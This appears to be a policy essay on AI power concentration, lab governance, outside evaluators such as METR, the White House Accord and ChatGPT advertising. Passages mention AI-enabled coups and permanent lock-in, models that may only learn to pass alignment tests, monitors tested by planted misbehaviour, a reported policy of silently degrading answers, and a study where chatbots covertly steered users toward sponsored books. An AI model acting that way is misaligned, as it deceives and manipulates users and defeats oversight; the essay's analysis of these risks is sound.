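If each approver also has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a good use, requiring all five to agree will block about 23% of good uses. Requiring only three of the five to agree reduces both kinds of error to about 0.1%, so a majority is often a better rule unless a mistaken approval would be far worse than a mistaken refusal.

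Extra approvers also quickly stop helping when their errors overlap. Suppose each of five people wrongly approves a harmful use 5% of the time, and one in five of those errors comes from a false belief that all five share. The chance that they all approve a harmful use is about 1%, roughly 30,000 times higher than if their errors were independent. Adding a sixth and seventh approver with the same belief would hardly lower that chance. Five executives who read the same test results, own shares in the same company and report to the same chief executive provide protection much closer to that of one approver than of five independent ones.

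### When everyone means well

The 5% in the model could stand for malice, but the problem can arise even when everyone has good intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want what is best for everybody, and any of whom can take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous scientific result. Each member estimates whether the step would do more good than harm. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the step is taken if even one member judges it worthwhile. So the group takes the step more often than it should, and the problem gets worse as the group grows.

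Suppose a step is harmful, with a true value of −1, and people's estimates of its value follow a bell curve centred on the truth with a standard deviation of 1. One person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the step is worthwhile. If five people judge independently, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 58%. If the step requires a majority vote, the chance that they approve it is about 3%.

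Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity", which discourages people in this position from acting on their own judgement alone. Such people might discuss the step and vote, defer to an institution, or reason that if nobody else has acted, their own estimate of its value is probably too high. Bostrom and his colleagues also recognise the reverse problem, in which any one member can spoil something good, which is also a drawback of a unanimity rule.

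The unilateralist's curse is a serious argument against giving everyone the weights of a dangerous model, because the decision then rests with the most reckless or mistaken person who downloads them. But private labs face the same problem, since each decides for itself whether it is safe to train the next model, and the most optimistic lab can go ahead while the others hesitate. OpenAI's pause in September didn't oblige anybody else to stop. The curse is a reason to make some decisions jointly, but it gives no particular reason to trust the leading company.

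### Single points of failure

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) against protecting society by keeping powerful AI in a few hands. They say the policy is hard to enforce because training a model of any given ability gets cheaper over time. It also reduces competition and makes everyone depend on a few companies and models, each a single point of failure. If a safeguard breaks or the weights leak, society will have had little practice at coping. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when AI causes harm. For example, email filters can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it.

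Konwinski adds in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a closed lab misses mistakes outsiders would catch. "Safety is error correction," he writes, citing medicine and aviation, where people could openly challenge assumptions. He takes the danger of AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks seriously, but thinks labs have begun to see themselves as governors of the technology. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen Claude's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it.

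The intrusions into American government websites support Konwinski's point about mistakes, because an outside group found what OpenAI had missed. But finding them didn't require giving everyone the model, so this evidence is a stronger argument for outside scrutiny of labs than for wider access to their most dangerous capabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger reply to the arithmetic is that the harm from misuse varies. A sole holder may do enormous damage because nobody else has a comparable capability to resist with. In the model, misuse is about four and a half times as likely with five holders as with one. Spreading the capability still reduces expected harm if a sole holder's misuse would be more than four and a half times as bad as misuse by one of five.

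The case for limiting frontier AI to a few holders may differ by capability. In cybersecurity, someone with a good model can use it to repair the flaws that an attacker's model would exploit, so wider possession could reduce the damage a lot. Wider possession probably wouldn't do the same for biological weapons, since having the attacker's model doesn't make anyone immune. The case for a few holders is strongest for biology, and it is a mistake to extend it automatically to a model's other capabilities.

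Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread through society slowly, like other important technologies, which would leave time to build defences. If AI research is now speeding itself up, there may be much less time than they assume.

### Control that nobody can undo

Concentrated control could be dangerous if it became permanent, not only if it changed hands. Grey and Segerie count "a stable unremovable totalitarian regime" as an existential risk, meaning that humanity couldn't recover from it, as it eventually could from a catastrophe. They also worry about value lock-in, in which AI fixes today's moral and political views in place before people can improve on them.

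Past dictatorships have had weaknesses that AI could remove. *AGI and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that an institution using AGI could plausibly last for millions of years with its goals intact, provided that no outside power or natural disaster destroyed it. Dictators die and their successors disagree, whereas people can copy an AI system exactly and check the copies for errors. If a later version began to interpret its instructions differently, the institution could restart the original and compare the two. Enough AI systems of this kind could police a society without getting tired, changing sides or doubting that the cause was just.

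That is a large proviso, because a rival country with comparable AI would count as an outside power, and a second lab might too. The argument also depends on the AI's goals staying fixed, and current models don't reliably do what their makers want even for the length of a training run. But alignment researchers are trying to fix this unreliability, so it is a poor reason to relax.

The labs' present power is far from permanent. Courts have heard complaints from Anthropic and California, competitors are only months apart, and customers can switch suppliers, though switching takes time. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and Huamani described the removal as still under way in late September, three weeks after that deadline. The litigation may explain part of the delay. A supplier whose models wrote a whole government's software and ran its offices would be even harder to replace.

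### Easy to capture and hard to dislodge

Power can be both fragile and too durable, because capturing control and removing whoever has it are separate tasks. AI could make it easier to capture control and harder to remove whoever has it.

Taking control of a lab may be easy. Four board votes were enough at OpenAI in 2023, and a stolen password or a secret government order might be enough elsewhere. Whoever takes control gets the weights, the chips and any authority the lab already has over its customers. Removing the new holder takes many people acting together, and those people need bargaining power.

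OpenAI's employees had leverage because the company was worth little without them. If AI agents had been doing nearly all their work, threatening to leave would have given them little leverage, and the board's decision would probably have stood. Staff who wanted to remove a chief executive would be in the same weak position. Automating a lab strengthens whoever formally controls it, however they gained that control. The leaders of an AI-enabled coup would have the same advantage over a whole state.

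Control that is easy to take and can become permanent is worse than control with only one of these problems. If control changes hands easily, it may pass through several people who don't abuse it, or who give some of it up, but it stops changing hands once it reaches someone who wants to keep it and can. If the chance of this were 2% each year, the chance of it happening within 30 years would be 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. The 2% is only an illustration, but a small yearly risk of a permanent outcome adds up.

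If a well-meaning holder entrenches himself to stop anyone worse from taking over, others lose the means to replace him if he changes or turns out to be wrong. Musk gave a similar reason for founding OpenAI, and his co-founders then worried that he would become the dictator. It is safer to limit what any holder can do. The limits must be in place before a bad holder arrives, and someone outside the holder's control must be able to enforce them.

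## Whether company promises and internal checks bind

OpenAI and Anthropic have each set up structures to restrain their own leaders, and most leading labs have published rules about when they will hold a model back. These checks bind a company only if someone can use them against its leaders' wishes and the leaders can't remove them when they get in the way. The table applies this test to the main checks.

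| Check | Who holds the power | What triggers it | Who can remove it | Has it stopped anything? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the OpenAI Foundation | The committee's own review | The Foundation's board, within conditions set by two states | No publicly known case |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees who own no shares | Elections to the board | A large enough majority of shareholders | No publicly known case |
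| Published safety frameworks | Each lab's management | Test results that cross a threshold | The lab that wrote the framework | They have added safeguards to some releases |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside staff, with the lab's consent | Whatever the evaluators find | The lab | No publicly known case |
| White House Accord | Each signatory | Each signatory's own judgement | Each signatory | No publicly known case |

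### OpenAI's Foundation

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and dismiss the company's directors, so on paper it controls the company.

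State attorneys general police the use of charities' assets, so OpenAI needed Delaware and California not to object, and their offices attached conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to hold back a model. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings. OpenAI must also tell Delaware's attorney general before making major changes to its governance.

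These conditions are stronger than a promise because a state official can go to court over them. Their weakness is that the two boards overlap. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all of the Foundation's directors were also directors of the company, and the conditions gave OpenAI a year to have at least two who weren't, counting Kolter. Most of the people who would have to overrule the company are therefore its own directors. The Foundation can also dismiss the chief executive, but when OpenAI's board did that in 2023, he was reinstated within five days.

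Elon Musk also challenged the restructuring, in a lawsuit over OpenAI's founding aims. In May 2026 a federal jury in California found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding, so the trial didn't settle whether OpenAI had kept its founding promises. It did show how hard it is for a private person to enforce those promises, even one as rich as Musk. That leaves the two attorneys general as the outsiders best placed to enforce them.

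### Anthropic's trust and its new shareholders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but instead of a charity it has a Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic designed the Trust in 2023 to have a handful of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. They hold a special class of share whose only real function is to elect directors. The number of seats they fill grew, and by spring 2026 their appointees were a majority of the board.

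The trustees can't veto a training run or a release. If they disliked what the company was doing, they would have to appoint different directors and wait for those directors to act. That could counter a slow change in the company's character, but it is of little use in an emergency. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's terms without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic justified this provision as protection against trustees who turn out to be foolish. That is a fair worry about a small group that appoints itself, but the provision means the Trust can restrain shareholders only as long as they don't unite against it.

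In February 2026, with the Trust in place, Anthropic made the biggest known change to its safety rules by dropping its pledge to stop training. Outsiders can't tell whether the trustees agreed with the change or could do nothing about it.

Anthropic's public listing in autumn 2026 made it easier for shareholders to sue the company for neglecting its public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can bring such a suit against a public benefit corporation, and they normally need 2% of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough, so a pension fund or a rich activist could now sue where previously only a large investor could. But such a suit would be hard to win, because courts generally defer to directors who have made an informed and honest decision.

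Securities law also penalises companies that mislead investors. According to Basu, Anthropic warned in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that tells investors this has good reason to describe its safety record carefully. But the law protects people who buy shares, and an honest warning in a prospectus doesn't protect anyone else.

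Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading when Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would delay its next model, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. This is the only data point so far on the fear that public shareholders will punish caution, and it is evidence against it. But one morning's trading is a poor guide to how investors would react to a delay of a year, or to one that let a rival take the lead.

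### Safety frameworks and their authors

The published frameworks govern testing and release, so they affect more decisions than either governance structure does. Their record so far is mixed.

Anthropic kept a demanding commitment when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, so it applied the stricter protections in its policy without waiting for proof that the model needed them. Just over a week earlier, however, it had made the security standard easier to meet by dropping the requirement to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model's weights.

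When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it stopped treating persuasion as a category of severe risk and left the problem to its terms of service. It also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it said so publicly. OpenAI was honest about how companies behave under competition, but the clause allows it to lower its standard in response to the least careful lab in the industry.

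Companies have strayed further from other promises. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. It dissolved the team responsible ten months later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. Google promised the White House in 2023 to publish safety reports on significant new models, but in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before publishing one. Google's defence was that the release was experimental, but Google itself decides which releases to call experimental.

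In all these cases the lab that made the commitment also interpreted it, changed it or let it lapse, and no lab paid a fine. Still, publishing a commitment makes it easier to notice when a company abandons it. Without a written policy, nobody would have known that Anthropic's standard for insiders had changed.

Anthropic is candid that its latest commitments may not last. Amodei describes them as experiments rather than permanent measures, Parekh notes. When Anthropic finishes training a model that goes beyond the current frontier, it now waits 14 days before using it to help make later models more capable, though safety and security work can start immediately. It has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, and it is moving more than 100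 technical staff to safety and security, in addition to dozens already moved.

These steps put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage. Parekh reports Amodei's point that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a large part of any lead. The 14-day wait is a much smaller disadvantage. If capability doubles about every four months, as Pistillo and colleagues estimate, two weeks is roughly a ninth of the doubling time. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, or half to three-quarters of that time.

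### Evaluators inside the labs

A promise to wait 14 days means little if nobody outside the company can check whether it waited. To address this problem, Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to embedded evaluators, an outside team with continuing access much like an employee's. The team would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how Anthropic trains its models as well as the finished models. Amodei considers this the key to verifying any agreement to slow down, because a lab won't hold back for long if it suspects that its rivals aren't doing the same. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

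On 18 September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner to attack its newest models in search of weaknesses and to test their alignment and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Accenture already runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but that neither source existed yet.

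A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence as one requirement for a good evaluator, which included owning no equity in the company being evaluated. Accenture is a doubtful case by that standard. With revenue of around $70 billion a year, it could survive losing the contract, but it is also a business partner that wants access to Claude on good terms.

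The same update announced that a team from METR had begun work and that SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, was also involved. It said Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six METR employees have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. METR will publish its results, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, cautioned that access isn't enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

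Within five weeks of Amodei's essay, outsiders were working inside Anthropic, which is very fast by any regulator's standards. But six people can't watch a company whose agents produce at least 50 million transcripts a week. If each read 50 transcripts a day, five days a week, together they would read 1,500, or about one in 33,000. Their time is better spent testing whether Anthropic's automated monitors work, for instance by planting bad behaviour and checking whether it is detected.

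It is also unclear what to measure. Cotra worries that the talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Labs publish scores on alignment tests, for example, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or has only taught it to do well on such tests. AI evaluators lack the shared professional rules that accountants use to check a company's books, so they have to help invent rules while applying them.

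### How independent METR is

SE Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check on Anthropic (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026).

Some objections to METR concern personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such connections would have to withdraw from an audit. Other objections concern METR's size and funding. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from the labs but accepts free use of their models for research, which could be worth millions of dollars. It also received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, had given money to that programme. Gyges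 suspects that everyone involved knew where the money would end up, but concedes that this is impossible to prove.

The last objection is that METR works inside Anthropic only with the company's permission. This is the most serious one, though Gyges ranks it as the least important. Even if METR recruited more staff, found other funders and moved to another office, Anthropic could still ask it to leave.

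METR has never presented itself as a regulator, and its staff have warned against the belief that it officially oversees all the labs and would raise the alarm if something went badly wrong. They have also said that the labs' willingness to share information limits outside evaluation more than METR's capacity does, which partly answers the complaint that METR is too small.

METR's published work doesn't look like that of a captured organisation. In spring 2026 it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the danger from AI agents working inside the companies. All four gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, no redacted information mattered to its conclusions. METR has also publicly disagreed with two of Anthropic's risk reports. After the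 first disagreement, in May, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines the two had discussed.

METR also negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether a finding depended on the missing material. It used this right in its November study of research speed, which includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic's agreement to these terms suggests that it wasn't seeking a flattering report.

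Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low. METR has not yet concluded that a model was too dangerous to keep running while Anthropic disagreed. If that happened, METR could say so publicly or stop working with Anthropic. Either would embarrass Anthropic in front of customers, recruits and shareholders, which would put real pressure on the company but would not stop a training run.

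Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have also been attacked for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI safety. Critics such as Gyges think these evaluators are too friendly with the labs, while others distrust them as activists. An evaluator with a legal mandate could withstand both complaints more easily than one that depends on its reputation.

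### The comparison with bank supervisors

Karpf thinks Amodei's comparison with banking leaves out the legal force that makes bank supervision work. The government requires banks to have supervisors on site, and banks that defy them face heavy fines. Without that force, he argues, industry captures the monitors, particularly when a lot of money is involved.

Karpf points out that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after years of fraud. Enron paid Andersen large fees for consulting as well as auditing,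 which gave Andersen a strong reason to keep its client happy.

The history of banking partly supports Karpf, but it suggests that who pays examiners matters less than who can dismiss them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, gets most of its funding from fees paid by the banks it examines. It keeps its independence because a bank can't refuse to pay, choose its examiners or dismiss them. Anthropic could copy most of this with a contract to pay into a fund that somebody else controls, for a fixed number of years and with no right to end the arrangement early. Such a contract would be a first step for a lab that wanted to prove Karpf wrong, but Anthropic hasn't announced one.

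Legal force isn't sufficient either. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had identified many of its problems, and the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings. The supervisors had the power to make the bank act but used it too slowly. An evaluator needs expertise, legal powers, and the nerve to use them. METR arguably has the expertise and the nerve already, so it would be a waste to dismiss its work because it lacks the powers.

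Karpf is right about the main point, though. In Amodei's example, the company has to accept supervision, but the arrangement he offered is voluntary. Amodei did ask governments to require the same of other frontier companies in the essay Karpf was answering, and embedded evaluators are among the five principles for legislation he proposed in November. The two disagree largely about how much the voluntary version is worth in the meantime.

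### The White House Accord

So far, the American government has sought voluntary cooperation from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

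The text commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits", which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training as well as after release. They must cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models don't break into other systems.
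2. An internal team that checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

This design is sensible and resembles how banks organise their risk management. Covering training matters because OpenAI's breaches in 2026 happened before release. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

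The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino notes, and it sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding". Each company picks its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. At Meta, even the fourth layer is weaker than it looks, because Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and can replace the directors who are supposed to oversee him.

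The signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but disagreed about how soon. Amodei called the Accord "a start", Basu reported, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility and credited the president. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

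The Accord may still have done some good. It put Meta and xAI on record as accepting outside assessment, and a journalist or a senator can now ask them who their auditor is.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on a lab's staff, who know where the problems are and which questions an outsider hasn't thought to ask. A dispute at OpenAI strained that relationship in October 2026.

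On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. All three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

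Either account could be true, or parts of both. A lab has to be able to discipline people who mishandle secrets. The details of an unfixed security flaw could do serious damage in the wrong hands, and sending them over an insecure channel is risky even when the sender means well. But a company that wanted to get rid of troublesome safety staff would probably describe the dismissals in much the same way. Only someone with access to the evidence and no stake in the outcome could settle the matter, and OpenAI hasn't published a finding from any such person.

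OpenAI's history gives people less reason to trust its promises. Until 2024, it asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the practice after Vox reported on it.

The dispute does damage regardless of who is right, because other employees saw three colleagues lose their jobs in a case that involved an outside evaluator. Unless they know exactly what they may tell METR, their safest choice is to say less. That matters more now that OpenAI has brought METR and three other groups inside for its embedded assessments. The company could easily write clear rules about what staff may share and protect anyone who follows them.

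### Voluntary checks as a draft of the law

The best defence of all these arrangements is that they are already in place. Congress has no settled plan for frontier AI, whereas Amodei's proposal led to evaluators being placed in Anthropic's offices within five weeks. Voluntary checks also let people find out what works before a legislature writes it into law. Nobody knew in 2022 what a safety framework should contain. Within a few years of Anthropic's first framework, California required large developers by law to publish one. The Accord's third layer came 17 days after Amodei called for embedded evaluators.

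Voluntary checks can become a template for law, and this has already happened once. But the company that writes the first draft has a big influence on the final one. Karpf objects that Amodei favours regulation that would require Anthropic's rivals to do what Anthropic already does. In June, OpenAI offered Washington a complete blueprint for federal law in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders, according to Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology. A company's draft can be good, but it is unlikely to contain the rule that would hurt the company most.

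Voluntary checks can also take the place of law. A government that doesn't want to regulate can point to a four-layer accord and say the problem is being handled, which is close to how Sacks described this one. It is hard to say whether this has delayed any legislation, because the administration was already reluctant to regulate.

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is the first rule of its kind at a frontier lab, and it took effect without anyone's permission. But it is only a quarter to a sixth as long as the one its author thinks the law should impose, presumably because a lab that waits alone falls behind its rivals. If Anthropic publishes what it learned about its new models during the wait and how much research it gave up, rather than just announcing that it waited, lawmakers will have evidence about what a lab would lose by waiting longer and won't have to take the company's word for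 it.

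## Advertising and the steering of users' attention and choices

In January 2026, shortly before it began showing ads in ChatGPT, OpenAI made promises about how it would advertise. They have the same weakness as its safety promises, which is that OpenAI itself decides whether it is keeping them. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, so even a small bias in its recommendations could change what many of them buy.

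### How advertising rewards attention

Most people use ChatGPT for free, and each conversation costs OpenAI money. Ads let OpenAI earn income from these users, and the amount depends on how many ads each user sees, how often they click, and how much advertisers pay per click. Someone who spends longer in ChatGPT can see more ads and also reveals more about their plans, budget and worries, which helps OpenAI pick ads they will click on. Advertisers pay more for those clicks, and the income funds a better free product that attracts more users.

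A chatbot can end up steering users against their interests even if nobody intends to manipulate them. If staff test two versions and keep the one that earns more, they may gradually favour longer conversations, or ones that lead to a purchase, whether or not these help the user. The same incentive also protects users to some extent, because irrelevant ads earn little and people may abandon a chatbot that gives them bad advice.

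OpenAI is under pressure to earn more. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), a study of advertising and subscriptions on AI platforms, cites a Reuters report that the company expects to spend around $600 billion on computing through 2030. Meanwhile, its ad prices fell quickly. By late March, a leaked sales document listed a thousand ad views for as little as $15, a quarter of the launch price, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*. When each view earns less, a company has to show more ads or get more clicks to increase its revenue.

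### What a chatbot can do that a search page can't

Search engines mostly choose ads to match a query, while social media companies choose them to match a person. A chatbot company can do both, as Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising* explains. Someone who types "flights to Mumbai" into a search engine reveals a destination. The same person might tell a chatbot that their father is ill, they have $700 and they need to leave by Friday. If the chatbot keeps a memory of past conversations, the company can still use those details next month.

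A search engine shows a list of results, and people can learn to skip the paid ones. A chatbot may instead recommend a single product and explain why it suits the user, so if a sponsor has influenced the recommendation, the user may have no separate ad to skip. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites estimates that 30 to 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that roughly 23% made a purchase with its help in December 2025.

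### How ads in ChatGPT work

OpenAI shows ads to adults on ChatGPT's free tier and on Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month in the United States. More expensive subscriptions have no ads. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company does not show ads to users who say they are under 18 or whom it predicts to be, and does not allow ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". Free users can opt out of ads in return for fewer messages a day.

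The ads are labelled and appear below ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI chooses them based on the topic of the conversation and, if the user allows personalisation, information from past chats and the user's responses to earlier ads. Advertisers can supply "context hints" that describe the conversations where their product might be relevant. They don't see the conversations, only totals such as the number of views and clicks.

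An auction then decides among the eligible ads. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, describes it as a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". Such auctions commonly multiply each bid by the estimated chance of a click. Suppose a meal-kit company bids $5 a click and its ad has a 2% chance of getting one, while a grocer bids $3 and has a 4% chance. The grocer wins because showing its ad is worth 12 cents, compared with 10 cents for the meal-kit company's. It pays just enough to beat its rival, about $2.50 a click. OpenAI's exact formula may differ, but in any auction like this, doubling the chance of a click is worth as much as doubling the bid, so it is valuable to know enough about users to show them ads they are likely to click.

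The machinery that chooses the ads is separate from the machinery that writes the answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations, and uses them to find possible ads.
2. A language model interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
3. Filters apply the advertisers' targeting and OpenAI's policies, and remove duplicates.
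4. The auction, not the language model, sets the placement and price.
5. A different model writes a neutral introduction to the ad.

The ad system has its own models and code, so it can fail without delaying the answer. It receives information from the conversation, but the ads are not supposed to affect the answer. This separation is a safeguard against an advertiser buying a recommendation. It does less to stop OpenAI from training ChatGPT in ways that happen to increase advertising revenue, because the people who decide how to train the model work for the company that sells the ads.

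### Checking the promises from outside

*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users can't tell whether OpenAI has subtly changed its answers to favour a product, because they can't see the training data or how the company adjusted the model. That is true of an individual user, but researchers can look for patterns across many answers.

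The early evidence is mixed. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* found that in 96% of placements, the advertiser was not among the sources ChatGPT cited in its answer. We would expect this if buying an ad doesn't buy a place in the answer, although a recommendation can favour a company without citing its website. SE Ranking also found ads on 28.7% of healthcare prompts, compared with 2.6% in Google's AI Mode, despite OpenAI's promise to keep ads away from health. SE Ranking sells tools to marketers, and its healthcare category may include harmless questions that OpenAI doesn't consider sensitive. Still, the figure is high enough that OpenAI should explain which healthcare prompts it considers sensitive.

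Researchers could run a better test by asking the same shopping questions from free accounts and Plus accounts, which show no ads, and comparing the recommendations. Both accounts would need to use the same model. This would detect answers that change when ads are switched on, but it would miss a bias that OpenAI had trained into the model for everybody. An auditor would therefore also need to see how the company chooses between versions of the model and whether advertising revenue affects that choice.

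### From a small test to a $3 billion business

OpenAI launched the ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on 31 August, put their annualized revenue at $1 billion, from tens of thousands of advertisers. Just after Cyber Monday, at the end of November, the figure was about $3 billion. Annualized figures project a short recent period over a full year, and shops advertise unusually heavily around Cyber Monday, so the latest one probably overstates what OpenAI will earn from the ads over the next twelve months.

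Even $3 billion is only about $2.50 a year for each of the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). Meta earned about $160 billion from advertising in 2024, or nearly $50 for each person who used its apps daily. The comparison is rough, since many ChatGPT users pay for a tier without ads or live in countries that don't have them yet. But OpenAI could earn much more from each user, and will probably be more tempted to do so as the business grows.

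### What the other companies do

Google puts ads closer to the answer than OpenAI does. Ads can appear above, below and, in some markets, inside its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on its search page, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Google has been more cautious with its separate Gemini app. In January it said it had no current plans for ads there, two days before OpenAI announced its test of ads in ChatGPT, Goldman (2026) reported in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*. Google can wait because its search ads already bring in far more than OpenAI's total revenue.

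Since December 2025, Meta has used what people in most countries say to its AI assistant to help choose which posts and ads to show them on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who asks the assistant about hiking might later see ads for boots, so advertisers can benefit even from conversations that contain no ads.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers. It argued that advertising would encourage the company to prolong conversations when the most helpful answer might be a short one. Anthropic makes most of its money from businesses and subscriptions, so refusing ads costs it less than it would cost OpenAI. The promise is also voluntary, like the pledge to stop training that Anthropic dropped in the same month.

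### When the sales pitch is in the answer

The best evidence that a chatbot can steer people's purchases comes from Salvi and colleagues. In January and February 2026, they asked 2,012 regular ebook readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly made one in five books "sponsored", so participants who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

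Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The researchers then asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

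| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

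Telling the chatbot to persuade nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book compared with the search page. Replacing the search page with a chatbot that had no such instruction made no significant difference. The five models were about equally good at persuading. Fewer than a quarter of the people who used a chatbot told to persuade noticed any bias, though those who did were usually right about which books it was promoting.

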